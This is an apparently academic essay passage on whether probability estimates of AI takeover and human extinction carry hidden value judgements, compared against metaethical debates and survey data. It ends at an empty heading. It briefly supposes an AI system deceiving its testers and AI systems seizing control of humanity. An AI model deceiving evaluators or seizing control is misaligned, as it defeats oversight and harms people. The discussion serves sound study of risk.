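Several people who estimated the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment at the February 2026 summit explained how they had interpreted the question. One didn't count a future as disempowerment if humans' considered preferences still had a major influence on it, even if no present-day humans were around. Another excluded futures in which people deliberately empower a successor species that keeps many human values, even if AI systems make the decisions. A third saw a significant chance of disempowerment but added that such a future might not be bad. A fourth wondered how much control most people have over their time even today.

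The organisers could have avoided some of this disagreement by defining "disempowerment" more precisely. "Existential catastrophe" is harder to define neutrally, because judging whether a future destroys humanity's long-term potential requires some view about what would be worth achieving.

Suppose Leila and Sam agree completely about what is likely to happen this century, but not about which outcomes are catastrophes.

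| Outcome | Credence of both | Leila's view | Sam's view |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI systems kill everyone | 4% | Catastrophe | Catastrophe |
| AI systems seize control and people survive without power | 6% | Catastrophe | Catastrophe |
| People willingly hand control to AI successors that share human values | 20% | Not a catastrophe | Catastrophe |
| People stay in charge | 70% | Not a catastrophe | Not a catastrophe |
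| Reported probability of existential catastrophe | | 10% | 30% |

Leila thinks the successors would carry on most of what makes human life valuable, and Sam thinks humans have to be the ones living it. They would accept the same bets on all four outcomes. Evidence that a handover is unlikely would bring their answers closer together, but as long as they agree about what the successors would be like, it wouldn't show whether a handover would be a catastrophe. Someone torn evenly between their views would report 20%. A figure that looks like a forecast can therefore include a person's uncertainty about ethics.

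Leila and Sam would both put the probability of extinction at 4%, assuming that some humans survive the handover. Even the meaning of "extinction" is uncertain in some cases, though this affects a much smaller set of futures. At least one AI safety researcher doesn't count it as extinction if people make an informed choice to turn themselves into something very unlike humans.

### Cremer and Kemp's criticism

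Cremer and Kemp (2024) argue in *Democratising Risk* that moral assumptions of this kind, often hidden, run through the whole study of existential risk. They say the outlook that has dominated the field is unrepresentative and puts enormous value on advanced technology, on lives better than human ones, and on creating as many happy beings as possible.

Cremer and Kemp's clearest example is Nick Bostrom's definition, under which humanity suffers an existential catastrophe if it never reaches "technological maturity", roughly the highest feasible level of economic productivity and control over nature. By that standard, a billion years of fair and sustainable life without major technological progress and extinction in a nuclear war next year would both be existential catastrophes. Cremer and Kemp suspect that many people would find it strange to group the two together.

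Ord's definition doesn't specify what humanity's potential is. He proposes that people first reduce the risks to a low level and then take their time deciding what to do with the future. Cremer and Kemp reply that nobody can identify the threats to humanity's potential without some idea of what it is, and that counting permanent dystopias as catastrophes already requires a view about which societies are bad. They think abstract definitions can be worse than Bostrom's in one respect, because readers can more easily reject values that an author states openly.

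Cremer and Kemp partly supply the best reply themselves. A large asteroid strike would rule out a great many futures that people might want, and most people would agree that humanity should avoid extinction. Nobody needs a complete theory of human potential to see that a hazard would destroy nearly all of it. This is a good defence of Ord's approach to asteroids, and of the part of his AI estimate that concerns extinction. It works less well for a permanent return to life without farming, which Ord counts as an existential catastrophe but someone who cares most about virtue, freedom or equality might not.

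Readers can also overlook the definition behind an estimate. Ord states his openly, but Cremer and Kemp observe that the media repeatedly report his 1 in 6 as the probability of extinction. They recommend studying the likelihood of extinction and global disasters separately from the ethics of extinction and of different kinds of society. They expect risk analysis to remain partly value-laden even then, and philosophers of science have given a general argument for this view.

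### Inductive risk and Jeffrey's reply

Richard Rudner set out what philosophers call the argument from inductive risk in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953). Scientists accept and reject hypotheses, but evidence never makes a hypothesis certain. They therefore have to decide how probable a hypothesis must be before they accept it, and that depends on how bad a mistake would be. For example, they should demand much stronger evidence that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

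A simple formula shows how the costs of error determine the standard of evidence. Let A be the loss from accepting a hypothesis that is false, and R the loss from rejecting one that is true. Accepting the hypothesis has the lower expected loss if its probability is above:

A / (A + R)

If the two mistakes are equally bad, as they might be for belt buckles, the threshold is 50%. If wrongly declaring a drug safe is 999 times as bad as wrongly rejecting it, the threshold is 99.9%. Rudner wondered how sure the Manhattan Project's scientists had been that the first atomic bomb test wouldn't set off an uncontrollable chain reaction, and why they had considered that sure enough.

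The argument clearly applies to anyone who says, without giving a number, that AI is safe or that it is an existential risk. It also applies to Nanda's claim that the risk from AI is at least 1%, because a person has to decide how sure to be of a lower bound before asserting it. Someone especially keen to avoid false alarms might assert only that the risk is at least 0.1%.

Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, replied that scientists shouldn't accept or reject hypotheses at all. Suppose tests make it fairly probable that a batch of polio vaccine contains no active virus. A doctor who plans to inoculate children should want more certainty than a vet who plans to inoculate pet monkeys, so no single decision to accept the hypothesis suits both. If the scientist just gives them the probability, each can weigh the possible mistakes.

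Ord's table follows this division of labour, since readers can use his 1 in 10 for AI whatever level of risk they accept. Jeffrey's reply also explains what is wrong with raising an estimate to be on the safe side. Suppose a forecaster thinks AI takeover has a 2% probability, but reports 10% because missing a real danger would be worse than raising a false alarm. A government that believes the 10% and then considers how bad a takeover would be will have counted that harm twice.

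### Whether choosing a probability requires values

Rudner had anticipated this reply. He argued that when scientists conclude that a hypothesis has a certain probability, they accept a second hypothesis about what that probability is. They must then decide whether the evidence for this second hypothesis is strong enough. Jeffrey answered that scientists shouldn't accept hypotheses about probabilities either. But he listed the objection among the weightiest difficulties for his view, and conceded that these might be "fatal".

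Whether Rudner's objection from inductive risk succeeds depends on how a person comes to have a probability. Someone may simply find that they are about 10% confident in a takeover, without having decided to be. If they never report this credence or act on it, the objection doesn't apply to it, because they haven't had to decide that the evidence is strong enough for anything and a mistake would have no consequences to weigh.

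Parker and Winsberg (2017) point out in *Values and evidence* that scientists often don't get their probabilities this way. A scientist's existing degrees of belief may be vague, missing or unreasonable, so careful scientists work out what their information supports and then adopt a figure. This describes Ord better, since his estimates are meant to be evidential probabilities. He had to decide when he had thought enough about AI and to settle on 1 in 10 rather than 1 in 8.

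But Ord could choose a figure without relying on moral considerations, by picking the one he thinks best fits the evidence. If 5% and 15% seem equally well supported, he can average them. How bad a mistake would be becomes relevant only if the evidence leaves several figures open and gives no way to weigh them, and then he could report a range. Rudner's objection therefore shows that values can influence a chosen probability, but not that they have to.

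The objection is strongest for people who advise others. In *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, Steele revives Rudner's conclusion for scientists who advise governments, based partly on the difference between private and public decisions and on the form in which advisers must communicate their results. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), for example, uses a fixed scale on which "exceptionally unlikely" means a probability of up to 1% and "very unlikely" means up to 10%. An adviser who puts the probability of a disaster between 0.5% and 2% could defend either phrase. The first might make a government complacent, and the second might make it spend too much on prevention. Reporting the range would avoid the choice, if the government allows it and understands the range.

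*Making Uncertainties Explicit* argues that scientists can live up to Jeffrey's ideal only when their choices of method add little uncertainty and nobody is likely to misunderstand or manipulate their report. It concludes that climate science meets these conditions poorly. Estimates of existential risk seem to meet them even less well. The result of Bates's survey depended heavily on how one summarised the answers, and journalists still confuse existential catastrophe with extinction.

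### Values built into methods and models

Heather Douglas extended the argument from inductive risk to choices researchers make long before they reach a conclusion. In an example Parker and Winsberg describe, a researcher testing whether a chemical causes cancer can't tell whether some tumours are malignant. The researcher may decide to count the doubtful ones as malignant, because declaring a dangerous chemical safe would be worse than the opposite mistake.

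Researchers who test AI systems face similar choices. Suppose an AI system clearly deceives its testers in 20 of 1,000 tests, and its behaviour in another 30 is hard to classify. The testers could report a deception rate of 2% or 5%, and their choice might depend on whether they worry more about missing real deception or reporting deception that didn't happen. Readers who know how the testers classified the doubtful cases can allow for this when judging how strongly the result suggests that an AI takeover will happen, and publishing all the counts would make that easy.

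The correction may be impossible if the choices are too numerous and too old. Eric Winsberg and Justin Biddle made this argument about climate models. Scientists often estimate the probability of a given amount of warming from the spread of results from different models. Modellers have spent decades deciding which processes to add and which to simplify, giving priority to quantities that matter to people, such as surface temperature. With other priorities, they would have built somewhat different models and reached somewhat different probabilities, even with the same knowledge of the climate. Later choices depend on earlier ones, so nobody can now work out how much each choice changed the result.

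Because this argument doesn't depend on the consequences of a mistake, it applies even to a private credence that nobody acts on, if the person used such a model to form it. Parker and Winsberg add that scientists who rely on their own judgement don't escape the problem, because working with particular models has shaped that judgement.

The influence of value judgements is limited, though. They need not push an estimate towards what the modellers would like to be true. If German meteorologists give priority to predicting rainfall in Germany, that doesn't make their model more likely to forecast rain in Hamburg. Parker also objects, in *Values and Uncertainties in Climate Prediction, Revisited*, that modellers often make choices for practical reasons, such as already having the computer code for one process but not another. She adds that coarse estimates are less sensitive to these choices.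 Slightly different models would change an exact probability, but they might not change the IPCC's judgement that an outcome is "likely".

Estimates of the probability of AI takeover rely on arguments such as Carlsmith's, rather than on simulations of the coming century like those climate models provide. Carlsmith's six steps reflect a particular concern with AI systems that seek power, and someone more worried about a dictator using AI would have chosen different steps. Other people can easily change a list of six steps, but it is much harder to correct for the habits of experts who have spent years thinking about AI in terms of a few such arguments.

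### Caution and boldness in choosing a prior

All these influences come from outside the credence itself, but the philosopher Richard Pettigrew thinks something like a value judgement also belongs inside it. In *Epistemic Risk and the Demands of Rationality* (2021), he applies William James's two aims, believing truths and avoiding errors, to credences. He argues that rational people may weigh these aims differently, and uses this to defend a strong form of permissivism.

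Pettigrew assumes that people want their credences to be accurate, meaning close to 1 for truths and close to 0 for falsehoods. If the evidence already gave AI takeover a definite probability, people's attitudes could not justify different estimates, because that probability would have the best expected score under a proper scoring rule. Pettigrew therefore considers the choice of a prior before any evidence comes in. At that stage a person has no probabilities to calculate an expected score from, and can only compare how well or badly each prior might turn out.

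Under the Brier score, where lower is better, a prior of 50% for takeover scores 0.25 whatever happens. A prior of 10% scores 0.01 if there is no takeover and 0.81 if there is one. A cautious person might prefer 50% because it minimises the worst possible score, while a bolder person might choose 10%, risking a very bad score for the chance of a very good one.

Pettigrew's rule gives a weight to the best case, another to the second best, and so on down to the worst. With only two possibilities, let w be the weight on the best case. For a prior p of 50% or less, the best case is no takeover, and the weighted score is:

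w p² + (1 − w)(1 − p)²

If w is at least one half, this is lowest when p = 1 − w. The same reasoning works in reverse for priors above 50%, where the best case is a takeover.

| Weight on the best case | Permitted priors for AI takeover |
|---|---|
| 50% or less | 50% |
| 80% | 20% or 80% |
| 90% | 10% or 90% |
| 99.9% | 0.1% or 99.9% |

These differences can persist after people update on the same evidence.

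This explains how rational people could disagree, but it doesn't fit the dispute over AI takeover very well. The same degree of boldness permits a prior of 0.1% or 99.9%, so boldness can't explain why sceptics chose the low figure. In this simple case, sceptics at 0.1% would also have to be much bolder than people at 20%, though they usually think of themselves as the cautious ones.

Schwarz, in *Pettigrew on epistemic risk and the demands of rationality*, raises a more basic objection. Someone who sees 17 birds on a remote island, all green, should become more confident that the next will be green. But on Pettigrew's account, a very cautious person must start by treating every complete possibility, here every sequence of bird colours, as equally likely. If each bird can be green or blue, two sequences of 18 birds start with 17 green ones, and these remain equally likely, so the cautious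 person still gives the next bird a 50% chance of being green. Pettigrew's account lets a bold person choose a prior that allows them to learn from the birds, but also lets them choose one on which seeing 17 green birds makes the next likely to be blue.

Pettigrew considers ruling out some of these priors by requiring credences to match known chances. Schwarz replies that people also need to learn in cases without well-defined chances, and AI takeover may be such a case. Some priors treat evidence so perversely that they seem unreasonable however bold or cautious the person is. In a later discussion, Schwarz sketches an alternative in which a person's degree of caution would ideally leave only one acceptable prior. Evidence would then determine the estimate, but only in combination with the person's attitude to error.

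### What a better definition can remove

Forecasters can remove most of the value judgements in "existential catastrophe" by asking about more specific events. Leila and Sam could publish their credences in all four outcomes and let readers add up the credences for the outcomes they consider catastrophic. People disagree about which values matter in a phrase such as "successors that share human values", so forecasters could ask separately whether the successors would be conscious, whether they would protect the remaining humans, and whether humans could take back control.

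This wouldn't remove most of the disagreement about AI. The experts and superforecasters in the 2022 tournament still gave very different probabilities of extinction, even though the definition of extinction hardly depended on anyone's ethics.

A new definition also can't remove the choices in a forecaster's methods. If forecasters publish their steps, the doubtful cases and the full range of credences, others can redo the calculation with different choices, but nobody can publish every assumption behind an expert's judgement.

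If Pettigrew is right, a person's prior will depend on their attitude to error, however precisely the question is worded. That attitude concerns accuracy, not what would be good for anyone. Someone who would welcome human extinction and someone who dreads it could be equally cautious about error and start with the same prior. The estimate would depend on something besides the evidence, but not on any moral view about the future.

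## Whether moral claims are less objective

Nanda's comparison could be true even if evidence doesn't settle the probability of AI takeover, because moral claims might be much less objective. Nanda's reason for thinking so is that nobody can make objectively convincing arguments in moral philosophy, but plenty of philosophers would disagree. The usual reasons for doubting that morality is objective also apply to claims about how confident people ought to be.

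### Realism, error theory and expressivism

Moral realists think that some moral claims are true regardless of what anyone thinks or feels about them. On their view, if it is wrong to cause human extinction, it would still be wrong even if everyone approved of it. Naturalist realists think that moral facts are part of the world that science studies, and may be facts about what makes creatures suffer or flourish. Non-naturalists think that moral facts are of another kind, and that people discover them by reasoning, perhaps much as they discover mathematical truths.

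Error theorists agree with realists that moral claims are meant to describe objective moral facts, but think no such facts exist. On this view, someone who says that murder is wrong makes the same kind of mistake as someone who calls a neighbour a witch. An error theorist can still hate murder and want to prevent it.

Expressivists think that moral claims express attitudes instead of describing facts. On their view, "murder is wrong" expresses disapproval of murder, much as a groan expresses pain. Expressing an attitude is different from reporting one. If "murder is wrong" meant "I disapprove of murder", it would be true whenever the speaker disapproved, and two people who argued about murder could both be right. Expressivists think these people disagree because their attitudes conflict, like two people who want to paint a shared room different colours.

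*Philosophers on Philosophy* (Bourget and Chalmers, 2023) reports a 2020 survey of English-speaking philosophers. According to PhilPapers' *Survey Results*, 62% accepted or leaned towards moral realism and 26% accepted or leaned towards anti-realism. A smaller group also answered a more detailed question, in which they could endorse more than one view. About 32% favoured naturalist realism, 27% non-naturalism, 11% expressivism and 5% error theory. About 21% favoured constructivism, the view that moral truths come from something people do or would do, such as agreeing on rules under fair conditions.

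A majority of philosophers can be wrong. *I think there's enormous variation in what people mean by "moral realism"* also expresses confidence that respondents understood the term in different ways. Still, anyone who assumes that morality is a matter of opinion sides with a minority of the people who study the question. Nanda's remark doesn't commit Nanda to that view, since moral facts could exist even if nobody could prove them to a sceptic.

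### Applying Mackie's arguments to belief

The philosopher J. L. Mackie made the best-known case for error theory in his 1977 book *Ethics*. He argued in part that people's ways of life explain the variety of moral codes better than the idea that some societies perceive moral facts badly. He suggested that people approve of monogamy because they live monogamously, rather than the other way round. He knew that scientists disagree too, but thought they did so because they were guessing from too little evidence.

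A lack of evidence certainly explains some of the disagreement about AI takeover. But Mackie's explanation of moral disagreement also fits, because safety researchers and superforecasters have spent their careers on different problems, and months of argument hardly changed their views. A question on which everyone has all the relevant facts can help show whether disagreement about rational credence comes only from a lack of evidence.

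One such question in philosophy is the Sleeping Beauty problem. Experimenters put Beauty to sleep and toss a fair coin. They wake her once if it lands heads and twice if it lands tails, and make her forget the first waking before the second. She knows all this. The question is how confident she should be, when she wakes, that the coin landed heads. The survey covers both this puzzle and several moral questions, so we can compare them.

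| Question to philosophers | Most common answer | Next most common |
|---|---|---|
| Is capital punishment permissible? | No, 75% | Yes, 18% |
| Should you divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five? | Yes, 63% | No, 13% |
| Is it ordinarily permissible to eat meat? | Yes, 48% | No, but animal products such as milk are fine, 26% |
| Can two people with the same evidence rationally disagree? | Yes, 70% | No, 19% |
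| How confident should Sleeping Beauty be of heads? | One-third, 28% | One-half, 19% |

More than half of those who answered the Sleeping Beauty question chose neither number, and many of them were presumably undecided. The puzzle is famous because it divides people, whereas nearly everyone agrees about ordinary coin tosses, so the table can't show that ethics is generally more settled than rational belief. But informed people can agree on every fact and still disagree about what to believe. If such disagreement counts against objective answers in ethics, it should also count against objective answers about rational belief.

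Mackie's other argument is that objective moral facts would be very strange. Such a fact would give everyone a reason to act in a certain way, whatever they wanted, and people would need a special ability to detect it. As *Companions in Guilt Arguments in Metaethics* explains, Mackie thought it less paradoxical in the end to deny that moral claims are true than to accept such facts.

The claim that the evidence supports a credence of 10% in AI takeover is strange in the same way. If it is true, it gives everyone who has the evidence a reason to be 10% confident, including those who would much rather be 1% confident. No instrument detects how strongly evidence supports a conclusion. Ramsey complained that he couldn't perceive the relations Keynes described between evidence and conclusions, and Mackie later made much the same complaint about moral facts.

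People also doubt moral claims because such claims can't be tested by observation. *Facts, Values and Quanta* describes a similar difficulty with probability. Before a lottery draw, we think Alice is very unlikely to win, but if she does win, we don't conclude that we were wrong. The paper argues that statements about probability therefore don't reduce to statements of fact about events. It also argues, as the physicist James Clerk Maxwell did, that probability theory is essentially normative, meaning that it concerns how people ought to think.

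Anyone who doubted the estimate of Alice's chances in the lottery could count the tickets or watch many more draws. They could do neither to check an estimate of the chance of AI takeover. Asking whether a claim can be checked by observation therefore distinguishes moral claims from claims about lotteries more clearly than it distinguishes them from estimates of existential risk.

### Companions in guilt

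Mackie expected defenders of morality to look for "companions in guilt", other claims that are just as strange as moral ones but that nobody wants to give up. Fletcher, in *Uneasy Companions*, explains how the strategy works: it finds features that make people uneasy about one subject in another subject, where rejecting the claims would be unappealing or impossible. With norms of belief as the companion, the argument runs:

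1. If strangeness and disagreement show that there are no objective moral norms, they also show that there are no objective norms of belief.
2. But there are objective norms of belief. Someone who learns that Jones's fingerprints are on the murder weapon, and knows nothing that explains them away, ought to become more confident that he is guilty, whether or not they want to.
3. So strangeness and disagreement don't show that there are no objective moral norms.

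The philosopher Terence Cuneo defended an argument of this kind in *The Normative Web* (2007). In support of the first premise, he argued that moral norms and norms of belief are alike in the ways that worry error theorists, and that they are hard to separate. For example, a juror who convicts a defendant without looking at the evidence has both treated him unfairly and reasoned badly. In support of the second, Cuneo argued that if there are no norms of belief, nobody has any reason to believe error theory, and anyone who argues for it seems to be relying on what they deny.

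Some error theorists reject the first premise. They can say that people who want accurate beliefs will get them by following the evidence. On this view, that is only a fact about what works, like the fact that people who want to stay dry should carry an umbrella, and it requires no strange facts. *Moral and Epistemic Error Theory* (2018) discusses the premise from an error theorist's perspective.

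This works well for fingerprints, because investigators have learned from past cases that fingerprints are a good guide to guilt. It works less well for AI takeover, which has no past cases. If someone who puts the risk at 1% or someone who puts it at 10% is being unreasonable, they must have broken some norm of belief that is more than a tip about what has worked.

Christopher Cowie makes a more general criticism in *Why Companions in Guilt Arguments Won't Work*. He grants that norms of belief are the most promising companion because, like moral norms and unlike facts about numbers or colours, they seem to bind people regardless of what they want. But he thinks the argument's two premises are in tension, which makes it either unsound or unpersuasive. He compares it with a debate about mathematics. Some philosophers believe in numbers, despite their strangeness, because science needs them.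 That is no reason to believe in other strange things that science doesn't need. Similarly, if people should accept norms of belief because they can't reason without them, an error theorist can accept those norms and still reject moral ones.

A defender could reply that "reason" means the same thing in "a reason to believe" and "a reason to help". If so, anyone who accepts reasons for belief has already accepted what seems strange about moral reasons, and it would be odd to object to it only in ethics. Campbell (2017), in *Companions in Guilt Arguments and Moore's Paradox*, defends the strategy by comparing the denial of binding norms of belief to "It is raining, but I don't believe it", a sentence that could be true but that nobody can sensibly assert.

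Cowie's criticism seems strong against anyone who hopes to prove moral realism this way, because even a successful argument would remove an objection to moral facts without giving a reason to believe in them. But a weaker argument is enough to challenge Nanda's comparison. People who dismiss moral claims because they are strange, disputed or untestable can't also say that the evidence makes 10% the right estimate of AI risk, unless they explain why the same complaints don't apply to that claim. They could instead say that a takeover will or won't happen and that they happen to be 10% confident that it will, but neither statement gives anyone else a reason to accept the 10%.

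### "Probably" as an expression of confidence

Some philosophers treat talk of probability the way expressivists treat talk of right and wrong. When someone says that AI will probably not take over, they may be expressing confidence that it won't, rather than describing a chance, the evidence or their own mind. Someone who says that a takeover is likely then disagrees with them, even though neither has described a fact about probability, because nobody could coherently be confident both that AI will take over and that it won't.

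Simon Blackburn set out this parallel in a 1980 paper, *Opinions and Chances*, and returned to it in *All Souls Night*, a reply to the moral realist Derek Parfit. His example in the reply is the probability that a horse called Eclipse will win a race. Von Mises wanted to ban probabilities for single events, which Blackburn compares to error theory in ethics. Ramsey was more charitable and started with what people do when they talk about a horse's chances, which is to offer and accept bets. A willingness to bet at certain odds isn't true or false, but people can express it as a claim about Eclipse's chances and then argue about the claim.

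Expressivists can still say that some people are better at judging probabilities than others. Blackburn imagines two bookmakers, Bill and Kevin. Bill watches the horses train, listens to gossip and can profitably offer odds of 100 to 1 against a horse when Kevin dares offer only 10 to 1. Bill sometimes blames himself after a race because he should have known better than to trust a certain stable boy, though he accepts that outsiders sometimes win. He can therefore say "I was wrong about Eclipse's chances" without thinking that the chances were a fact he had failed to see.

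Parfit objected that expressivists can't explain what makes a moral attitude mistaken. They might say that a mistaken attitude is one a person would give up from an improved standpoint. But Parfit thought "improved" could only mean less likely to be mistaken, which is what they were trying to explain. Blackburn replies by repeating the objection word for word with "betting dispositions" in place of moral attitudes. It then sounds much less convincing, because anyone can see why one bookmaker can be better than another.

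The reply depends on Bill's profits, though, and a forecaster can't earn similar profits from AI takeover because there is no long series of takeovers to bet on. A forecaster can become a better judge of takeover only by becoming better informed, more careful or more consistent. Blackburn gives a similar list of ways to improve a moral outlook, which includes being better informed and more coherent but adds sympathy and imagination. His parallel between probability and ethics is therefore closer for AI takeover than for horse racing.

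Later philosophers have developed both sides of the parallel together. In his talk *Bayesian expressivism* (2013), Seth Yalcin starts from the view that the language of probability expresses credences, then asks how a similar account might work for "ought". Both accounts face the Frege–Geach problem. Someone who says "If lying is wrong, getting your brother to lie is wrong" isn't expressing disapproval of lying. Yet "lying is wrong" must mean the same there as it does on its own, or the speaker couldn't combine the two claims to draw a conclusion. The same is true of "If an AI takeover is likely, governments should act", which a person can say without any confidence that a takeover is coming. Rothschild (2012) argues in *Expressing Credences* that this is a problem for any reasonable account of how we attribute graded judgements to people, not only for expressivists.

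Even if there are no facts about probability, some estimates can be better than others. Sarah Moss argues in *Probabilistic Knowledge* (2018) that a belief such as "it is probably raining" can count as knowledge even though it doesn't describe the world in the ordinary way. If she is right, a person could know that AI takeover is unlikely, and someone who thinks it likely could be wrong. Expressivists about ethics similarly want to say that people can know that murder is wrong, even though this belief doesn't describe the world in the ordinary way either.

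### What a prediction has that a moral claim may lack

The clearest difference between risk estimates and moral claims is that an AI takeover will either happen or not. Even an expressivist about "probably" can accept this. If a takeover happens, someone who was 90% confident of it will have been closer to the truth than someone who was 1% confident. If moral anti-realists are right, no event or fact could make one person's confidence that causing extinction is wrong closer to the truth than another's.

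Because of this difference, forecasters share the aim of accuracy. Blackburn accepts that bettors all take for granted that winning is desirable, while people often disagree in ethics about what is desirable. Two people who argue about whether future people matter as much as present ones may have no common aim by which to judge their views. This is probably the best argument for Nanda's comparison, though sharing an aim doesn't let two forecasters know which of them is closer to it before the outcome is known.

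Evidence can also change credences for reasons that both sides recognise. A reliable way of catching deceptive AI systems would lower most people's estimates of the risk, and it is hard to think of a similar discovery about whether future people matter equally. But moral judgements do respond to reflection. Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, asked people to compare three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of humanity, and one that kills everyone. Among British participants who ranked the outcomes in that order from best to worst, only 23% thought that the step from 80% to everyone was worse than the step from nobody to 80%. The share was 50% among those who first read a short text asking them to consider the long-term consequences.

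Probability estimates can change without any evidence about the hazards. In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026), some Americans took a 10-to-15-minute lesson in multiplying the probability of an outcome by its value. The lesson taught a method of reasoning, though its examples included a volcano. Afterwards, their median estimate of the chance of human extinction this century was 5%, compared with 12% among those who hadn't taken the lesson.

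Another difference is that everyday experience corrects bad predictions. People who always expect rain eventually notice how often they are wrong, but nothing so obvious corrects a mistaken moral view. Some philosophers add that evolution would have favoured moral feelings that helped our ancestors cooperate and raise children, whether or not those feelings matched any moral facts. An accurate sense of danger would also have helped our ancestors survive, so this argument gives less reason to doubt everyday judgements of risk. But it gives little reason to trust anyone's sense of how likely AI takeover is, because neither experience nor evolution has ever corrected judgements about such an event.

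Realists can reply that moral claims are true or false too. If wrongness consists in something like needless suffering and the loss of good lives, then evidence about what extinction would involve is also evidence about whether causing it is wrong. If moral truths are more like mathematical truths, people can discover them without observing anything. Either way, an 80% credence that future people matter equally would be nearer to or further from the truth, just as a credence in AI takeover would be. The difference is that a takeover either will or won't have happened by the end of this century, while there is no date by which everyone will find out whether future people matter equally.

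This reply weakens the contrast but doesn't remove it. Everyone can agree on what would count as AI systems killing all humans, whereas realists disagree about what makes an act wrong. So the claim that AI will cause extinction is more clearly objective than the claim that causing extinction is wrong. But Nanda's empirical claims were about how likely AI is to cause extinction. Agreement about what would count as extinction only partly makes the claim that the risk is 10% more objective, because a single outcome can't show whether 10% was the right estimate.

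### Agreement about extinction and future people

If "objective" means that people agree in practice, surveys can directly test whether moral claims are less objective than probability estimates. Coleman and colleagues asked members of the public in the United States and China whether human extinction would be bad, and how likely it was in roughly the next century. The samples were small, at 143 to 251 people each.

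| Answer | US, 2022 | China, 2023 | US, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction would be bad | 68.6% | 69.9% | 66.1% |
| Neither good nor bad | 24.9% | 21.0% | 27.1% |
| Extinction would be good | 6.5% | 9.1% | 6.8% |
| Average estimate of its probability | 20.1% | 22.5% | 15.4% |
| Gave a probability of at least 1% | 73.5% | 75.5% | 76.7% |

People who thought extinction would be bad outnumbered those who thought it would be good by at least about eight to one. No single probability had nearly that much agreement. In the 2022 American sample, the median estimate of extinction risk was 5% but the average was 20%, because some people gave very high figures. Yet slightly more people put the risk at 1% or above than said that extinction would be bad, so a loose claim about probability can get as much agreement as a basic moral claim. These estimates covered extinction from any cause, though. For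 AI alone, the typical superforecaster in the 2022 tournament put the risk below 1%.

More people would presumably agree that causing extinction is wrong than that extinction would be bad, because someone who thinks the world would be no worse without humans can still object to killing eight billion people. Schubert and colleagues asked an American sample to choose whether extinction would be "bad" or "not bad", and 78% chose "bad". When asked whether they had a moral obligation to prevent it, participants answered 5.7 on average, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 7 (definitely yes).

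People agree less when a moral claim depends on people who don't yet exist. In the control groups, only 23% of British participants, 19% of Americans and 37% of a group of Oxford students thought that losing the last fifth of humanity would be worse than losing the first four-fifths. Among those told that survivors would build a long and wonderful future, the shares were 77%, 67% and 77%. Many people therefore care about what extinction would prevent, but their answers depend on how good they expect the future to be. Americans were also close to neutral on whether the world gets better when a happy person comes into existence, with an average of 4.45 out of 7.

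People disagree even more about whether future people count equally. Law, Young and Syropoulos (2026), in *Americans Underestimate National Levels of Concern for Future Generations*, asked about 500 Americans how much moral concern they had for each of the next 50 generations. On average, concern reached zero after 28 generations, or about 700 years, but answers varied widely, with a standard deviation of 21 generations. Many respondents would have given distant generations less than equal weight long before their concern reached zero. Law and colleagues cite other studies in which roughly 20% of Americans showed very high concern that didn't decline for more distant generations.

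People give more generous answers when asked in other ways. *Responsibility to future generations* finds concern for future people across 34 countries, even when people alive now would have to give something up. The Conversation's *Society actually does want policies that benefit future generations* mentions an American study in which most people chose to share benefits equally when the question was about generations instead of years. But *Older people may place less moral value on the far future* describes a survey asking people to weigh improving 1,000 lives today against improving lives 500 years from now. Some respondents favoured present people no matter how many future people would benefit, and older respondents were more likely to do so.

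People's actions are an unreliable guide to which of these answers is closest to their real view. Fairbrother, Arrhenius and colleagues (2020) point out in *How Much Do We Value Future Generations?* that weak action on climate change could mean that people don't care about future generations, or only that they doubt the policies would work.

These results fit Nanda's impression that people agree more about extinction than about the far future. They also suggest that people misjudge how much others disagree with them. When Law and colleagues asked a second group of Americans to guess how many generations ahead the average person's concern extended, the average guess was 21 generations, about 175 years too short.

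## How the empirical and the moral question depend on each other

Nanda's comparison is useful only if disputes about existential risk are mainly about probabilities, as Nanda believed. People can agree about the probability of AI takeover and still disagree about what to do, because they care about different people or tolerate different amounts of risk. They can also disagree about the probability and make the same decision, if all their estimates are high enough to justify it.

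### Claims of "at least 1%"

People who put the risk from AI at 2%, 10% and 60% all agree that it is at least 1%, which is all that many decisions require. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley argue that the US government should spend far more on preventing nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters. They take most of their risk estimates from other people, including Ord, but say the figures needn't be perfectly accurate, since it "often suffices that the risks exceed some low value".

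Shulman and Thornley propose measures that would cost up to $400 billion over a decade. They expect these to lower the probability of a catastrophe that kills at least 5 billion people by at least 0.1 percentage points. That would save about 181,500 American lives in expectation, where a one-in-a-thousand chance of saving a thousand people counts as saving one. The US Department of Transportation values a life at no less than about $7 million when it decides which safety measures are worth their cost. Using that figure, and discounting the benefits by 7% a year because they come in the future, Shulman and Thornley value the measures at $646 billion. About $517 billion of this benefits Americans who are already alive, which is more than the measures would cost, so the case doesn't depend on future generations.

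The case also holds if the estimates are somewhat wrong, because the measures would still pay for themselves if they lowered the risk by only 0.06 percentage points. But that reduction is possible only if the risk is at least that large to begin with. Shulman and Thornley put the total risk for the decade at about 1.85%, and someone who put it at 0.05% would have to reject their conclusion.

The economist Charles Jones makes a simpler calculation, reported by Stanford's business school (Stanford GSB, 2026). If a life is worth $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than the average American produces in a year. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) finds that spending at least 1% of GDP a year to reduce this risk is justified in most of the scenarios he considers, even if future generations are given no weight.

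For other decisions, the level of risk that matters depends heavily on what people value. In slides from the same year, Jones (2025) asks whether to develop AI that would make the economy grow much faster but might kill everyone. People who get a lot out of becoming even richer should accept a risk of up to 33%. If extra wealth soon stops mattering much to them, they should accept only 2% or less. But if AI would also halve death rates, even these people should accept about 25%. Two people who both put the risk at 10% and agree about future people could therefore still disagree about whether to build the technology. *Some "meta-cruxes" for AI x-risk debates* lists risk tolerance as a main source of disagreement, along with how far to trust untested arguments and how far to defer to experts.

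### Thorstad's objection

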